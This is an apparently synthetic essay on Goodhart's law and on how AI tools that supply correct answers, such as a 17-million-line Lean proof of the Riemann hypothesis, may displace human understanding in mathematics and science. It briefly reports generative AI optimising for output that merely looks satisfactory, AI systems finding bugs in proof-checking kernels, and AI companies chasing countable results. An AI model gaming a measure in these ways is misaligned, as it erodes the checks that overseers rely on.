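# When correct answers displace understanding: Goodhart's law and scientific knowledge

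## Background: measures, targets and tools that deliver answers

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is a statement about the distribution of the prime numbers. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Volunteers checked it by machine within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) points out that no human has read all of the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

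Mathematicians and scientists want research to produce true statements, but also explanations, methods that will work on the next problem, and people who know how to use those methods. For most of the history of science, researchers seldom solved a hard problem without producing some of these too, so solved problems could serve as a measure of the rest. AI systems that return correct answers on request weaken that connection. This is partly a measurement problem, of a kind that economists and anthropologists encountered well before computers could prove famous theorems.

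### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, a school that wants its pupils to know algebra cannot observe their knowledge directly, so it sets a test and infers their knowledge from the scores. This works tolerably well when the scores have few consequences, because pupils who know more algebra mostly score higher. But if a ministry ties the school's budget to its average score, teachers start to drill pupils on past papers and the examiners' habits. Scores then rise, but people can no longer tell from them whether pupils' knowledge of algebra has risen, stayed the same or fallen.

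Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist who studies such failures in fields from economics to evolutionary biology, uses test scores as his example in the interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (University of Bonn, 2023). He adds that proxies are unavoidable, because people almost always have to decide on incomplete information. He also says that pressure on a proxy pushes it away from its goal but does not necessarily make it useless, because managers know that their firm would go out of business if its internal performance indicators lost all connection to product quality.

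The effect is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. Central banks had targeted certain monetary quantities because those quantities had moved in step with other things the banks cared about, but the relationships then broke down. In a recollection that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says the oil shock and property bust of 1973–74 would have loosened many economic relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed worst in the quantities that the authorities had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly proposed a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

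Most people now quote a broader version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised this wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the national audit of teaching and research in British universities. Goodhart had in mind a central bank that tries to exploit a correlation in economic data, but Strathern's wording covers any measure, including those universities use to judge scholars. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a definition that is easier to test, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. This can happen through at least four mechanisms.

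### Tools that deliver answers

A solution-extraction tool gives its user the answer to a question without requiring them to work out or know the reasons for it. Such tools are much older than AI. An engineer in 1950 who needed the logarithm of 7.3 could look it up in a printed table without knowing how the entry had been calculated. The table's compilers knew the method, and a curious engineer could have learned it from them or from a textbook.

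Perhaps nobody has ever understood why a black-box predictor's answers are correct. For example, a laboratory might fit a model to measurements on a hundred thousand chemical compounds to predict whether a new compound will dissolve in water. The fitting procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the predictions match the measurements, and no chemist chooses any of those numbers for a reason he or she could state. The user gets an answer and a record of how often earlier answers were correct.

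An AI prover takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof that spells out every inference from the axioms to the theorem, including thousands that any mathematician would skip. But there is no one who has read these steps and can say which ones are central to the argument.

Users of any of these tools can still go on to understand the answer, as the engineer would by studying logarithms later. But the definition concerns whether the answer is available without that understanding. It therefore describes a way of using a tool as much as a kind of machine. A mathematician who asks an AI system to find the hole in her own half-finished argument still has to understand the argument, so she is not extracting an answer.

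### What a check in Lean establishes

A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out so that a program can check it. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), and it is now the most popular such language among mathematicians. They write definitions, statements and proofs in it as code, and build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting each step only if it follows from what came before by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from Lean's axioms, regardless of the proof's length or its author's reputation.

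Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

A successful check can still mislead if the statement in Lean differs from the one people have in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Stating this in Lean for all "natural numbers" makes it false, because Lean counts zero among them and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement, but it will not accept any proof of it. The mistake is easy to spot in two lines of code but much harder to spot in ten thousand. A subtler mismatch occurred in about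 38 of the 290 mathematical papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. The code for these papers did not state their main theorems.

The kernel itself may also contain a bug. De Moura (2026) acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI systems have become very good at finding such bugs. His team responded by supplying several more kernels with Lean. The hope, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, is that a mistake in one checker will be absent from the next. Breitner also created a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

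These doubts are settled for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. But none of this explains why the hypothesis is true. A kernel checks the step containing a proof's central idea exactly as it checks a step that reorders a sum, and its output is the same for both. The Lean and Mathlib communities end their certificate by looking forward to the work that will explain the new ideas.

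### The argument for displacement

Three months before Alpöge's announcement, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that mathematicians might soon be in this situation, with a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He gave the warning in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay that grew out of a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and connected the danger to Goodhart's law. His argument, extended from mathematics to research in general, has four steps.

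1. Research aims at understanding as well as at answers. Solving open problems is only one entry in Tao's list of the goals of mathematics, which also includes developing theories, understanding the world and training the next generation.
2. Solved problems have served as a proxy for understanding. Tao observes that progress towards one of these goals usually brought progress towards the others, so that mathematicians could pursue one or two and leave the rest unspoken. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, give the reason: for most of history, anyone who wanted to prove a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true.
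3. The new tools produce solutions without that understanding.
4. Reward and effort follow the solutions, and so they drain away from understanding.

Tao has two reasons for thinking that AI will weaken the proxy more than earlier technology did. The first is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at satisfying a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. The second is that AI companies stand to profit from achievements they can count and announce. Formal checking removes much of the first concern where correctness is at issue, since a proof that merely looks right will fail the check. The commercial motive remains, and it favours results that a company can certify quickly, as it cannot with explanations.

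Every step of the argument is open to doubt. Some people value mathematics chiefly for its results. Hales writes that what matters to him is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. On that view, a certified theorem has most of its value even without an explanation. The link between solutions and understanding may also have been weaker in the past than it now seems. Tao himself notes that the literature was growing, and major proofs were becoming longer and more specialised, before modern AI arrived.

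It is also unclear how long solutions will keep arriving without explanations. Two days after Alpöge's announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page working guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide is far from finished and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). But it shows that the kind of tool that produced the proof is also being used to explain it. What researchers are rewarded for and where they put their effort are matters of custom, which can change. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining one, and researchers who let a machine find a proof could spend the time they save working out what it means.

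How much these doubts matter depends on which conclusion the argument is meant to support. The weak conclusion is that answers are now weaker evidence of understanding than they used to be. The strong conclusion, displacement itself, is that people produce less understanding than they otherwise would because effort and reward have shifted to answers.

The weak conclusion can hold even when the strong one fails. Suppose that the members of a field solve ten problems a year and can explain all ten solutions. AI tools arrive, and the next year they solve a hundred problems and can explain twelve of the solutions. The weak conclusion holds because the share of solutions they can explain has fallen from all of them to about one in eight. The strong conclusion fails if they would have kept explaining ten a year without the tools, because they now understand slightly more than they would have. If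 they could explain only four of the hundred solutions, both conclusions would hold.

Goodhart's law by itself supports only the weak conclusion. Manheim and Garrabrant define it in terms of the relationship between goal and proxy, and they remark of one case that a weakened relationship does not imply a worse outcome overall. The strong conclusion is closer to a related law they quote from the social scientist Donald Campbell, that heavy reliance on a social indicator will also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The school fits the weak conclusion if it drills pupils on past papers after hours, and the strong one if the drilling takes time that used to go to algebra.

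For research, then, the strong conclusion requires that finding answers and gaining understanding draw on the same limited resources, such as working hours, posts or students' attention. It also requires comparing what people understand with what they would have understood without the tools, which cannot be done by counting unexplained proofs.

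## What understanding adds to a correct answer

The argument that correct answers can displace understanding begins with the claim that research aims at both. If that claim is false, nothing of value is lost when a tool gives correct answers but no understanding. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They think scientists would not be satisfied with the oracle without also understanding how it made its predictions. That is probably true, but people sometimes want things that do them little good, so the claim that research aims at understanding needs a better defence.

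### Two students and a braking car

Ada and Ben have the same physics exercise. A car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes, slowing by 5 metres per second every second. How far does it go before it stops? Ada copies 40 metres from the answer key. Ben reasons that the car needs four seconds to stop and that its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, or 10 metres per second, so it travels 40 metres. A teacher who sees only the answers will give them the same mark.

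Then the teacher doubles the car's speed. The key has no entry for this, so Ada is stuck. Ben sees that the car will take twice as long to stop, at twice the average speed, so it will go four times as far, or 160 metres.

Most philosophers who write about understanding would say that Ben understands why the car needs 40 metres and that Ada does not. They disagree about what Ben has that Ada lacks.

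Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science at Radboud University, takes understanding to be the ability to use a theory. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his criterion that a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Ben meets this criterion when he sees, before doing any arithmetic, that a faster car needs disproportionately more road to stop. On de Regt's account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

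The criterion for theories is only sufficient, so a theory might be intelligible without meeting it. De Regt also leaves open which features make a theory usable, since physicists with different skills have relied on mechanical models, pictures or other aids. The reviewer worries that this is too permissive, because a just-so story invented to fit the facts could also be intelligible and consistent.

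Alison Hills, another philosopher, described understanding in 2016 as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why p, where q is the reason, can explain why p, do the same in similar cases, and conclude that p when she learns that q. Hills says she has the relationship between p and q "under [her] control". In the exercise, p is the fact that the car needs 40 metres and q is how its speed falls as it brakes. Ben can work out p from q, and he can use the same reasoning to find that the car needs 80 metres on a wet road that halves its braking. Ada knows p but not q.

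Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), denies that such abilities are special. In his view, understanding why something happens is just knowing a good explanation of it. Understanding comes in degrees, and at minimum a person believes a roughly correct explanation. Other things being equal, she understands better if she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together, or if her grasp is closer to scientific knowledge, which she gains by comparing an explanation with its rivals.

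Suppose the key prints Ben's reasoning below the answer, and Ada learns it by heart. By Khalifa's standard she now has minimal understanding. De Regt and Höhl, in their review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, object with the example of a student who believes her professor's explanation of an electric circuit but has no idea what would happen if someone replaced one of its LEDs with a resistor. They argue that answering what-if questions is an ability beyond believing, or even knowing, an explanation. Their position seems stronger, since Ada could recite every line of Ben's reasoning and still not know what would happen if the car went faster.

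But Khalifa can rank Ada well below Ben too, because she took the explanation on trust and did not weigh it against any other. The dispute therefore matters less than it first appears for tools that deliver answers. On all three accounts, having only the answer "40 metres" falls short of understanding, and an explanation supplied with the answer adds little to Ada's understanding until she has worked with it.

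### The feeling of understanding

Ben probably also feels that the matter has become clear. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that this feeling is a poor guide to truth. Scientists and lay people take it as a sign that an explanation is correct, but Trout traced much of it to two ordinary biases. People are overconfident in their own judgement, and once they know how something turned out, they think they could have predicted it. Many explanations in the history of science also felt right but were false. Physicians who blamed an illness on an excess of black bile, for example, presumably felt that they understood it. Trout concluded that the feeling is valuable only when the explanation is accurate. Carl Hempel, who laid much of the groundwork for the modern philosophy of explanation, had dismissed understanding in general as a psychological by-product of science that philosophers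 could ignore, as Krenn and colleagues recount.

*An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, but to some extent they are talking about different things. De Regt separates the sense of understanding from the understanding of theories and of phenomena, as *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) explains, and regards the sense of understanding as the least important of the three. Ben might feel just as clear about braking if he believed that doubling the speed doubles the distance. He would answer 80 metres instead of 160, and the teacher would discover that he had not understood. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes measuring understanding by the range of changed circumstances for which a person can predict what will happen, and by how precise the predictions are, although science also requires people to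 be able to communicate what they have understood.

Trout's argument therefore works against a scientist who cites the feeling that a theory makes sense as evidence for it. Experiments support him here, showing that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices. The argument has much less force against Ben, who has solved the changed problem while his teacher watched.

### Is an unexplained answer progress?

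Even if Ben has something that Ada lacks, science might not need it to advance. *What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird, 2007) argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. On that view, a longer answer key is progress, provided that scientists have good reason to trust its entries. *Scientific Progress* (Dellsén, 2016) replies that science advances when, and only when, scientists can correctly explain or predict more of the world than they could before.

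To decide between the two views, Dellsén looks for cases in which knowledge and understanding do not increase together. One comes from Bird, who imagined researchers counting, measuring and classifying the billions of grains of sand on a stretch of beach. Bird grants that this would add little to progress because it would add little to understanding, but says his account does not cover the rate of progress. Dellsén replies that Bird then needs a further theory to explain the rate, whereas an account based on understanding explains it directly.

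In Dellsén's view, some knowledge adds nothing to understanding. A satirical article reported a strong correlation between the number of storks around Berlin and the number of births outside the city's hospitals. The correlation is real, so a reader gains knowledge, but she can't explain or predict births any better than before.

Dellsén also describes a case in which understanding grew without any gain in knowledge. In 1905 Einstein showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, small particles suspended in a liquid should jiggle visibly. He suspected that this was the Brownian motion others had observed, but his information was so imprecise that he declined to say whether it was. Many physicists also still doubted the molecular theory. Dellsén concludes that Einstein did not know that the theory was true or that the phenomenon was real, yet his explanation was one of the great advances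 in physics.

A defender of Bird could say that Einstein at least learned that the theory would explain the motion if both were real. But that seems to count too much as progress. In the 14th century, Nicole d'Oresme and his contemporaries believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. If Oresme had devised a false theory to explain this, he too would have learned what his theory would explain if it were true, and Bird himself denies that this would have been progress.

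*Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* rejects Dellsén's criticisms of Bird's account, which others also still defend. The examples are also less relevant to AI, because facts about sand grains and storks are trivial, while a formula for a vaccine that works for reasons no one can explain is not. Still, Dellsén establishes that a count of known truths is a poor measure of progress, and the argument from Goodhart's law requires only that.

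He also allows that answers can be valuable before anyone can explain them. He says raw data may promote progress without being progress. In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén later defined progress as research that enables relevant members of society to understand something better. A machine-checked proof that no one had yet explained could meet that definition if it gave mathematicians what they needed to explain it.

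Dellsén's definition of understanding includes prediction, so a person who can foretell the weather from a range of barometer readings has some understanding of the weather, even if she cannot explain it. But he holds that to grasp how to predict something, a person must be able to anticipate how it would behave if circumstances were different. Ada does not meet this requirement by consulting an oracle about every new car, even though she gets the right braking distance each time. She begins to understand braking only when she can predict the oracle's answers herself.

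### Why mathematicians prove theorems again

Khalifa's account covers only empirical phenomena, not mathematics, where a proof already gives conclusive reasons for its theorem. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) points to evidence that mathematicians want more from a proof than this. The literature often contains several proofs of the same theorem, but one would be enough if the only purpose of a proof were to establish that the theorem is true.

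One of his examples concerns sums of two squares. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4², and the same is true of any two such numbers. One way to prove this is to multiply out the brackets, add and subtract 2abcd, and rearrange:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this. But Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious, and it is hard to see from the calculation why those two squares turn up.

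Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives a² + b², which is called the norm of a + bi, so a sum of two squares is the same thing as a norm. If you replace i with −i throughout a correct multiplication, it stays correct, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore a norm, and hence a sum of two squares.

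As with the braking car, the difference shows when the problem changes. Suppose someone asks whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b², such as 3 and 11, has the same form. A reader who has only checked the algebra has to start again, while one who has followed the Gaussian proof can replace i with a square root of −2 and see that the product must have that form, as 33 = 1² + 2 × 4² does. Nobody doubts the algebra in this case, though mathematicians sometimes look for another proof because they are unsure of the first.

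Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people who study a proof want to know whether its steps are correct and also "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote more broadly in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* about what mathematicians are trying to do. He measured their success by whether they help people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", and denied that they are trying to meet a quota of theorems.

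Avigad also quotes Thurston's observation that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then discover that they did not really want the list. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about their proof. De Toffoli and Duede go further and question, in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, whether an argument that nobody understands is a proof at all.

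Avigad himself proposes that mathematical understanding consists of abilities to reason. If a teacher is asked what she means by saying that a student understands groups, the algebraic structures used to study symmetry, she will list things the student can do, such as recognise examples and apply the theorems. The proposal also fits the way mathematicians talk about a whole field. Number theorists say that Riemann's work on the zeta function made it possible for Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Riemann had not proved the theorem himself, but he had given later mathematicians a way to reason about it.

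### What an oracle could supply

An instrumentalist can accept all of this and still think that prediction and control are enough. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a version of this view against de Regt, on which explanations contribute to knowledge only by helping theories fit the observations. Even some arguments for explanation seem to concede the point. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo says in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* that people gain from explaining past events because it helps them predict and intervene later. That reason for explaining is much weaker if a tool predicts better than they can.

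The view is most persuasive when lives are at stake. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) largely accept the objection that if AI could find a cure years sooner, it would be wrong to wait until people understood it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use the new treatment once it had passed clinical trials, while researchers tried to explain it. They admit that the money for that research could have paid for other discoveries, but they think it is worth spending because people who cannot explain what they rely on are badly placed to foresee and correct its failures.

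A hypothetical oracle might answer every question correctly but never give a reason. Whether its answers would be enough depends on what people want from understanding, and they often conflate four things: explanation, transfer to new cases, error detection, and satisfaction for its own sake.

The oracle cannot explain why its answers are true, but it could still help a person find an explanation. If Ada asked it for the braking distance at ten different speeds, she might notice that the distance grows with the square of the speed, and then try to work out why. She would not have to do the experiments, but she would have to work out the explanation herself.

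The oracle can replace much of what people gain from transfer. Ada does not need to understand braking to find out about a faster car if she can ask the oracle again. Krenn and colleagues imagine a computer that discovers the best battery material yet, and they argue that chemists would gain understanding from this only if they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without computation. The chemists could ask the computer about the next material too, as an instrumentalist would point out, but they would still have to know what to ask. Someone who reads the Gaussian proof of the theorem about two squares may well start to wonder about a² + 2b², which they would have no particular reason to do if they had only heard that the theorem is true.

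The value of being able to catch errors depends on how people know that the oracle is reliable. If a misprint in the answer key turned 40 metres into 400, Ben would notice, because a car that starts at 20 metres per second and slows down for four seconds cannot go further than 80 metres. Ada would copy the mistake. A perfect oracle would have no errors for Ben to catch, but people can check a real tool only on questions whose answers they can find another way, and its record on those questions may not carry over to new ones. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids found in life on Earth. Walker (2025), in *The Death Of The Scientist*, points out that it would need more data to handle the hundreds of amino acids found in meteorites.

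Other tools can do some of this checking, as the independent Lean checkers did for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is harder to use them to detect that someone has asked the wrong question. If someone forgot to exclude zero when stating Fermat's Last Theorem, a perfect oracle would correctly reply that the statement is false, and a person who did not know what the theorem was about might believe that the theorem itself is false. Understanding also helps mathematicians repair proofs. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that one misplaced sign can invalidate a long argument, but that mathematicians are more likely to be able to fix the mistake without abandoning the idea if the proof has a clear strategy.

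The oracle cannot supply the satisfaction of working something out. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, says that for him the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding. But he thinks many mathematicians actually value the feeling of illumination that comes from proving something new or finding a beautiful theory. Trout's objection does not apply to them, because someone who enjoys this feeling for its own sake is not using it as evidence of anything. Heidari and Mohseni also hold that understanding is an achievement with its own value, beyond the knowledge it yields. That may be right, but it is a weaker argument for public funding than the practical ones, since most taxpayers will never share in the achievement.

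### Whether a machine could hold the understanding

If understanding consists of abilities, an AI system could have it and need not be an opaque oracle. Avigad says that a theory of mathematical understanding can set aside whether the abilities belong to students, algorithms, neural networks or communities. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues looked for computers that could generalise observations and apply scientific concepts to new phenomena by themselves, and found none. But the systems of 2026 prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and Rubinstein used three of these systems to write his guide to the Riemann proof. If abilities are the standard, it is hard to deny that these systems have some understanding of mathematics.

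In March 2026 Klowden and Tao still thought that people could tell human work from a machine's by asking for a coherent explanation and defence of how the work was produced. They wondered whether people would change the test again if machines learned to pass that one too. On de Regt's or Hills's account, people would have little reason to, because a machine that can say what happens to the braking distance when the road is wet, and why, is doing what Ben does.

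Heidari and Mohseni argue that a machine's understanding would still not fulfil the aim of science. They define that aim as human understanding, so their conclusion is partly true by definition, but they also give reasons for the definition. They argue that people want science to help them decide how to act on the world, and that if only machines understood it, people could not contest or correct what they were told.

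Scientists already depend on what other people understand, and few physicists can derive all the results their instruments rely on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in those cases someone in the community does understand, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If a machine explains its answers well, people can question it as they would an expert, but they can't hold it to account in the same way, because it has no reputation to lose and they can't sanction it as they would a colleague.

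The two authors accept that this might change. They say that if people could verify that an AI system was reliable and shared their aims, the practical case for human understanding would be weaker, but understanding would still be just as valuable in itself and just as important for letting people govern themselves. So a machine's understanding might be enough for many practical purposes. It could give people explanations, apply an idea to new cases and find mistakes, as long as they had some independent way to check that it was doing these things well. A machine that understood a proof could also teach it, so people with the time and a reason to learn would understand it too.

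## How a solved problem came to stand for understanding, and how the link fails

The teacher changed the problem and found out that Ben understood braking. A university hiring a number theorist can rarely do the same, because few people on the hiring committee know her subject well enough to think of a revealing question. They can much more easily find out what she has proved, and for a long time that was a sensible substitute for testing her understanding.

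### Why the proxy worked

Besides solved problems, Tao's list of the goals of mathematics includes a lasting community, a shared body of knowledge and works of enduring beauty. He describes how solving problems used to advance the other goals. Someone working on a hard problem would develop a new technique. Other researchers would take it up, train students in it and write textbooks about it, and the resulting theory would prove useful elsewhere. A department that hired people for the problems they had solved would therefore do much for the other goals too.

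Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, makes a stronger claim in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He writes that solving a big conjecture used to be a "cryptographic proof" of a genuine conceptual advance. A digital signature is easy to check but practically impossible to produce without the secret key. In the same way, other mathematicians could check the proof of a famous conjecture, but its author could not have found it without a new idea. He reasons that proving theorems is extraordinarily hard for human minds, so people could make progress only by patiently building concepts and getting used to them.

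Bessis's own career is an example. He made his name by solving a classical problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The proof depended on a definition from another of his papers, which he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definition the better piece of mathematics, but under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earned no credit and the best jobs went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He thinks these rules did little harm as long as concepts and theorems nearly always came from the same people, and that they even left less room for nepotism, because a theorem is easier to judge than an idea.

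Mathematicians also tell a story that David Hilbert, when asked why he had never tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, replied that he did not want to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs. The eggs were the mathematics that people invented while failing to prove the theorem. Whether or not he said this, in his 1900 lecture on open problems he credited the problem with leading Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, which became central to algebraic number theory. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s was fruitful too, because other number theorists took up his methods. But the story's premise is that a problem is worth more than its answer, and that a solution without new methods would be a loss.

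Solving a problem has not always brought understanding. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, from early 2026, Tao calls the problem "kind of a proxy for measuring progress" in mathematics and mentions the four-colour theorem, which was proved by brute force. No one has since found a conceptually elegant proof, and he thinks perhaps no one ever will. He expected the Riemann hypothesis to be different. Mathematicians prized it partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two distant areas.

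That expectation may still be right, since the proof by Alpöge and Claude may well contain such a connection. But if a person had found the proof alone, at least one human would have had the new idea in mind, whereas now it may be somewhere in 17 million lines of code. A solved problem can still be good evidence that a new idea exists, but it can be much weaker evidence that anyone has grasped it.

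### From a first proof to a textbook

Tao states the goal of solving problems five times, each time adding something the previous version lacked, to show how much the simple goal leaves out. The five versions give five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, communicating it, getting the community to digest and accept it, and canonicalising it.

If mathematicians aimed only to produce as many solutions as possible, most of the solutions would be wrong. Tao remarks that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

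Verification removes wrong proofs but doesn't ensure that anyone reads the correct ones. One website collects the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific 20th-century mathematician. By August 2026 it had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

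One could then also require proofs to be well written. Tao finds AI systems nearly flawless at spelling and grammar but poor at emphasis, since they often dwell on trivialities and rush through the most original part of an argument. They are improving. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, had experts referee its second batch for exposition as well as correctness. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems earned a passing grade.

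But Tao also thinks that a proof can be too well written. A human author who struggles with a step usually leaves traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. An AI system that removes every trace of difficulty may produce a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. A referee's approval would not reveal this, because the referee checks whether the text is clear and correct, not what a student could do after reading it.

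Even a clear proof contributes little until other mathematicians use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but other mathematicians still have to digest the result themselves. Journals rely on volunteer referees for much of this digestion. If researchers aimed only to get results accepted, they could fill the journals with theorems that had been proved once but not integrated into the rest of the subject.

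A theorem gets that place through canonicalisation, in which mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and teach it to students. Tao considers this stage the slowest, the most valuable and the one that AI tools can do least to optimise. Canonicalisation would not be enough by itself either. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, as saying that no one can find the right definitions by pure thought. Mathematicians need problems on which they cannot make progress without a new concept, so if they only reworked old results, they would have less and less material to rework.

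When proofs were scarce, mathematicians mostly didn't have to manage the later stages, because finding a proof took so long that the rest of the community had time to absorb it. AI has accelerated the first two stages far more than the last two, so a solution is now a less reliable sign that the rest will follow.

### Four ways for "solved" to part from "understood"

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each can lead people to solve a problem without understanding it, and several can occur together.

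The regressional effect comes from selecting on any imperfect measure. Suppose a committee gives a prize each year for the most spectacular solution. How spectacular a solution is depends partly on its author's understanding and partly on luck. Bessis describes a common kind of luck, in which one mathematician states a problem, a second develops a concept for some other purpose, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem and gets the credit. The committee will therefore tend to select for luck as well as understanding, and on average the winners will understand less than their results suggest. This happens even if no one cheats, and it would happen with any other imperfect measure.

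The extremal effect arises when people apply a relationship they learned from ordinary cases to extraordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Mathematicians learned to associate proofs with understanding when proofs were written by people, who could at least explain their own. In April 2026, Bessis imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though he did not expect this exact scenario. The proof that arrived seven months later was more than eight times as long. Experience with proofs written by people is a poor guide to how well anyone understands a proof of that kind.

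In the causal effect, someone who relies on the measure makes it unreliable by intervening to raise it. A funding agency might notice that research groups which solve many problems also understand their fields well, and so pay for every group to have an AI prover. The number of solved problems would go up, but without the understanding that had led the groups to solve problems before. The agency's observation was correct, and would have stayed correct if the agency had used it only to choose which groups to fund.

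The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own aims. When First Proof released its first ten problems in February 2026, the mathematicians behind it wanted to learn what AI could do for working researchers. As Bessis sees it, the AI companies needed to solve at least as many problems as their competitors. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whom Bessis quotes, thought the attempts had together produced correct solutions to six to eight of the ten. Many of these solutions were very hard to check, and their main ideas were often unclear. Litt observed that human authors often develop useful new objects and terms as they write a solution, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead". OpenAI was not sure which of its own solutions were correct. For all this to happen, the companies only had to want solved problems more than explanations; they did not have to act in bad faith. Bessis sees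 a similar conflict of aims in a dispute over the formalisation of a proof about sphere packing.

### Why the largest errors matter most

These effects need not be severe, because a measure can be slightly wrong about everything and still pick out good candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on how likely very large errors are, that is, on the tails of the error distribution.

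El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. In research, G could be how much understanding came with a solution, and M how impressive the solution looks. They then ask how strongly M and G are still correlated among the solutions with the highest M.

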